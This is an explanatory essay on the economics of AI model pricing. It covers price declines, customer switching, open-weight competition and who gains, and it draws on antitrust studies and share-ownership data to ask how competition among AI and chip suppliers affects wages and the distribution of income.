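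The two estimates measure different things. The OECD's index covers the whole market, so it falls more slowly than the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Suppose the best model scores 60 on a test and costs $13 per million tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge. A year later, a new small model also scores 60 and costs $1, while the best model scores 80 and still costs $13. The price of a score of 60 has fallen 13-fold, but a customer who always buys the best model still pays $13, though for a better model.

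The OECD measures the price per token, while Epoch measures the cost per question, which also falls when a model needs fewer tokens to reach an answer.

The OECD's figure better reflects what a typical customer has gained. Epoch's is more relevant to workers whom AI can replace, because an employer needs only the cheapest model that can do the job. If the price of AI sets a clerk's wage, as in the simplest model in the previous section, a rapid fall in the price of a fixed level of ability would quickly lower that wage.

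Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. The pace also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

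Some of the fall in prices may be temporary. In a comment on Epoch's article, the economist Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so the lower prices could partly be a subsidy to users.

### How customers choose between models

As AI models have become cheaper, customers have mostly switched to better ones instead of paying less per token. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. But the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly level during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million tokens it produced.

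Users also moved quickly to new models. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of its usage, and none of them had existed in February.

Individual companies switch less than those figures suggest. On Azure, more than half of the companies used only one model in a given month, and most of the others still did over 90% of their work with a single model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its customers on OpenRouter replaced the previous version with the new one almost one for one, while usage of the leading rival models hardly changed. This could reflect loyalty to a better product or reluctance to rewrite software, and the data don't show which.

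A developer can also face little competition for a particular kind of work. Demirer and colleagues calculated HHIs of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and nearly 8,000 for translation, all well above the figure for the platform as a whole.

### What open-weight models add

Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can run such a model and sell access to it. The number of companies selling access to models through OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because of open-weight models. At least ten companies offered each of the 14 most widely available of these models.

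Sellers of open-weight models can't charge much more than their costs, because a customer can get the same model elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Their prices also changed more often, in 10.5% of weeks compared with 0.9% for closed models, weighted by usage. Developers of closed models compete mainly by releasing new models rather than cutting the prices of old ones.

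Yet most customers pay the higher price for closed models. In Demirer and colleagues' detailed figures, open-weight models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, though their introduction puts the share below 30% throughout. The tests may miss things that closed models do better, or customers may care about privacy, support or a familiar brand.

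Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge a high price for a given ability, but the developer can still charge a high price for its newest model.

### Why spending rises while prices fall

Demirer and colleagues estimated how customers respond to price by comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model. When one company cut its price by 1%, its usage rose by about 1.1%. Some of that increase came from competitors, and some from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper sellers. If every seller cut its price by 10%, total usage might rise by only 6%, so customers would spend about 5% less.

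That is the response over days, but over years customers find new uses for AI, and total spending has risen sharply. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Demirer and colleagues, estimates that businesses' spending on direct access to models grew from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year.

AI agents add to this because, as the OECD notes, they use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. Suppose a developer cuts its price from $10 to $2 per million tokens. At the old price, a chatbot answer of 2,000 tokens cost 2 cents. If the customer now has an agent do the whole task with a million tokens, the bill is $2. The customer spends 100 times as much even though the price per token has fallen by 80%, presumably because the finished task is worth more than the answer was.

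### Whether consumers, businesses or chip suppliers gained

People who use chatbots directly have gained. Caoui (2025) estimated their consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, from experiments in which people chose between two models' answers. This surplus rose by 38% to 54%, or $37 to $53 per user per month, between 2024 and 2025. For the average user, smarter models accounted for 61% of the gain. The dollar amounts in this preliminary draft are less reliable than the direction of the change, because choosing between answers is not the same as paying for them.

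It is much harder to tell whether businesses that use AI have passed their savings on to customers. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now did work that they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Some employers are probably saving money as a result, but the survey doesn't show whether their customers pay less. Firooz and colleagues found that AI use is associated with higher markups, which suggests that businesses keep at least part of the savings.

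A large part of AI developers' revenue goes to the companies that supply their computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Much of this money eventually reaches chip companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data center. If Nvidia supplied everything in those servers at its recent gross margin of about 75%, $45 of every $100 spent on the data center would be its gross profit. The real figure is lower, because other companies make some of the parts and some data centers use Google's or Amazon's chips.

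Competition among developers has given users better and cheaper AI without reducing chip companies' profits. It may have increased them, because each developer needs more computing power to keep up with the others.

### What happened after antitrust lawsuits

AI prices fell while the technology was also improving, so the fall alone can't show how much competition contributed. Antitrust lawsuits are a better test of competition's effect, because they can alter competition in one place while the technology changes everywhere.

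Babina, Barkai and colleagues (2024), in *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity*, collected all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the US Justice Department filed between 1971 and 2018. Most of the alleged violations involved bid rigging, price fixing or agreements to divide up a market. For their main analysis, they excluded merger and national cases and kept only the first lawsuit against each local industry in each state. The resulting sample has 470 lawsuits in industries that serve nearby customers, such as waste collection.

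The study compared each industry with the same industry in states where the department hadn't sued, and adjusted for changes that affected the whole state. Suppose employment in waste collection grew by 12% in Louisiana after a lawsuit and by 5% in states without one. If employment in Louisiana's other industries also grew 2 percentage points faster than in those states, the estimated effect of the lawsuit would be 5 percentage points.

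On average, employment rose by 5.4% and the formation of new businesses by 4.1%. Payroll grew more than employment, so average pay rose too. Sales hardly changed even though companies employed more people, which suggests that they produced more and charged less for it, as the theory of market power predicts. The gains began in the year of the lawsuit and didn't fade in the data, which cover an average of 25 years afterwards for each industry.

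Babina and colleagues measured labor's share as payroll divided by sales and found that it rose by 3.5%, so a share of 20%, for example, would become 20.7%. The same proportional rise in labor's share of income across all nonfarm businesses would take it from 52.8% to about 54.6%, reversing only a sixth of its fall since early 2000.

The Justice Department presumably prefers to bring cases with strong evidence and serious harm, so extra lawsuits might achieve less. But if companies in other states stopped colluding when they heard about a lawsuit, the comparison understates its effect. Not every study finds immediate gains for workers. Babina and colleagues cite research by Giacinta Cestone and colleagues in which European cartel investigations led to mass layoffs at listed companies, although employment in those industries later recovered.

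Local service industries are an imperfect guide to AI. Local contractors that stop rigging bids can compete for more work almost at once, but Nvidia's rivals can't expand that quickly while memory and advanced manufacturing are scarce. Babina and colleagues say their results don't cover nationally dominant companies, because there is no similar market elsewhere to compare them with.

The effect on jobs would also differ. Nvidia had only about 36,000 employees in early 2025, so a 5.4% increase would add about 2,000 jobs. Most of the effect on workers would come through the companies that use its chips, and cheaper AI, unlike cheaper waste collection, can replace office workers.

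### The Bell patents

The Bell System ran most of America's telephone network and owned the equipment maker Western Electric and the research laboratory Bell Labs. In 1956 it settled a seven-year-old antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to stay out of other industries and to license all its existing patents for free. Any American company could then use 7,820 patents, many of which had uses unrelated to telephones.

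*How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, a sign that they were building on its inventions. Over the next five years, citations were 17% higher than the researchers would otherwise have expected. More than two thirds of the increase came from individual inventors and young, small companies.

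Almost none of the increase in innovation came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made, so competitors had nobody to sell to even though they could use Bell's technology for free. In the final published version of the paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

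This is a warning to AI regulators that sharing technology may achieve little if the dominant company still controls access to customers. A rival to Microsoft's Copilot needs access to customers' files as well as a good model, and a rival to Nvidia needs customers whose programs will run on its chips.

But the study of the Bell case counts patents, so it doesn't directly measure effects on wages or prices. Free licensing also couldn't discourage the work behind Bell's inventions, because they already existed, but a chip designer that expected to give away its next generation of technology might spend less on developing it. A seven-year lawsuit is poorly suited to a market where the leading models last a few months, though it might still be in time for chips or office software, where the leaders have lasted much longer.

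### Who owns the profits

When competition lowers a supplier's profit, its shareholders lose money. The poorer half of American households held 1.1% of corporate shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%*. The richest tenth held more than 87%, according to an April 2026 Yahoo Finance article by Hillary Remy, which a forum user reposted as *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*. The top tenth also did nearly half of all consumer spending, according to the same article.

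Suppose competition forces a supplier to cut its prices, so that it loses $100 of profit and its business customers save $100. Suppose also that American households own all the companies involved, in the same proportions as they own shares in general. Ignoring taxes and any change in output, the gains and losses are roughly:

| | Richest tenth | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the supplier's shareholders | −$87 | −$13 |
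| Gain if business customers keep the saving | +$87 | +$13 |
| **Net result if they keep it** | **$0** | **$0** |
| Gain if they pass it on to consumers | +$50 | +$50 |
| **Net result if they pass it on** | **−$37** | **+$37** |

If business customers keep the saving from lower prices, the money moves from their suppliers' shareholders to their own. Total profits and total wages don't change, so labor's share of income stays the same.

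If consumers get all of a $100 saving, about $37 moves from the richest tenth of households to everyone else. The poorer half lose only about $1 as shareholders, and they surely do much more than 1% of the country's spending, so they would gain overall. Labor's share of income rises slightly because profits fall while wages stay the same. Businesses will often pass on only part of a saving, and each $10 they pass on moves about $3.70.

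These figures are rough, partly because the article may rank households by income for spending and by wealth for shares. They also leave out retirement accounts such as 401(k)s, which the Federal Reserve counts separately and which are spread more evenly. The richest 1% held about 12% of the money in such plans in early 2026, according to Federal Reserve data. If retirement accounts held a quarter of the supplier's shares, and the richest tenth owned half of that quarter, the transfer would shrink from $37 to about $28.

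A particular supplier's ownership may also differ from the average. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* count shares in privately held corporations along with those in listed companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. They cover only American households, although foreign investors own American shares too. If foreigners owned a fifth of the supplier, a price cut that saved its customers $100 would cost American shareholders $80. Americans as a group would gain $20 if all the customers were American consumers, but lose $80 if all the customers were abroad.
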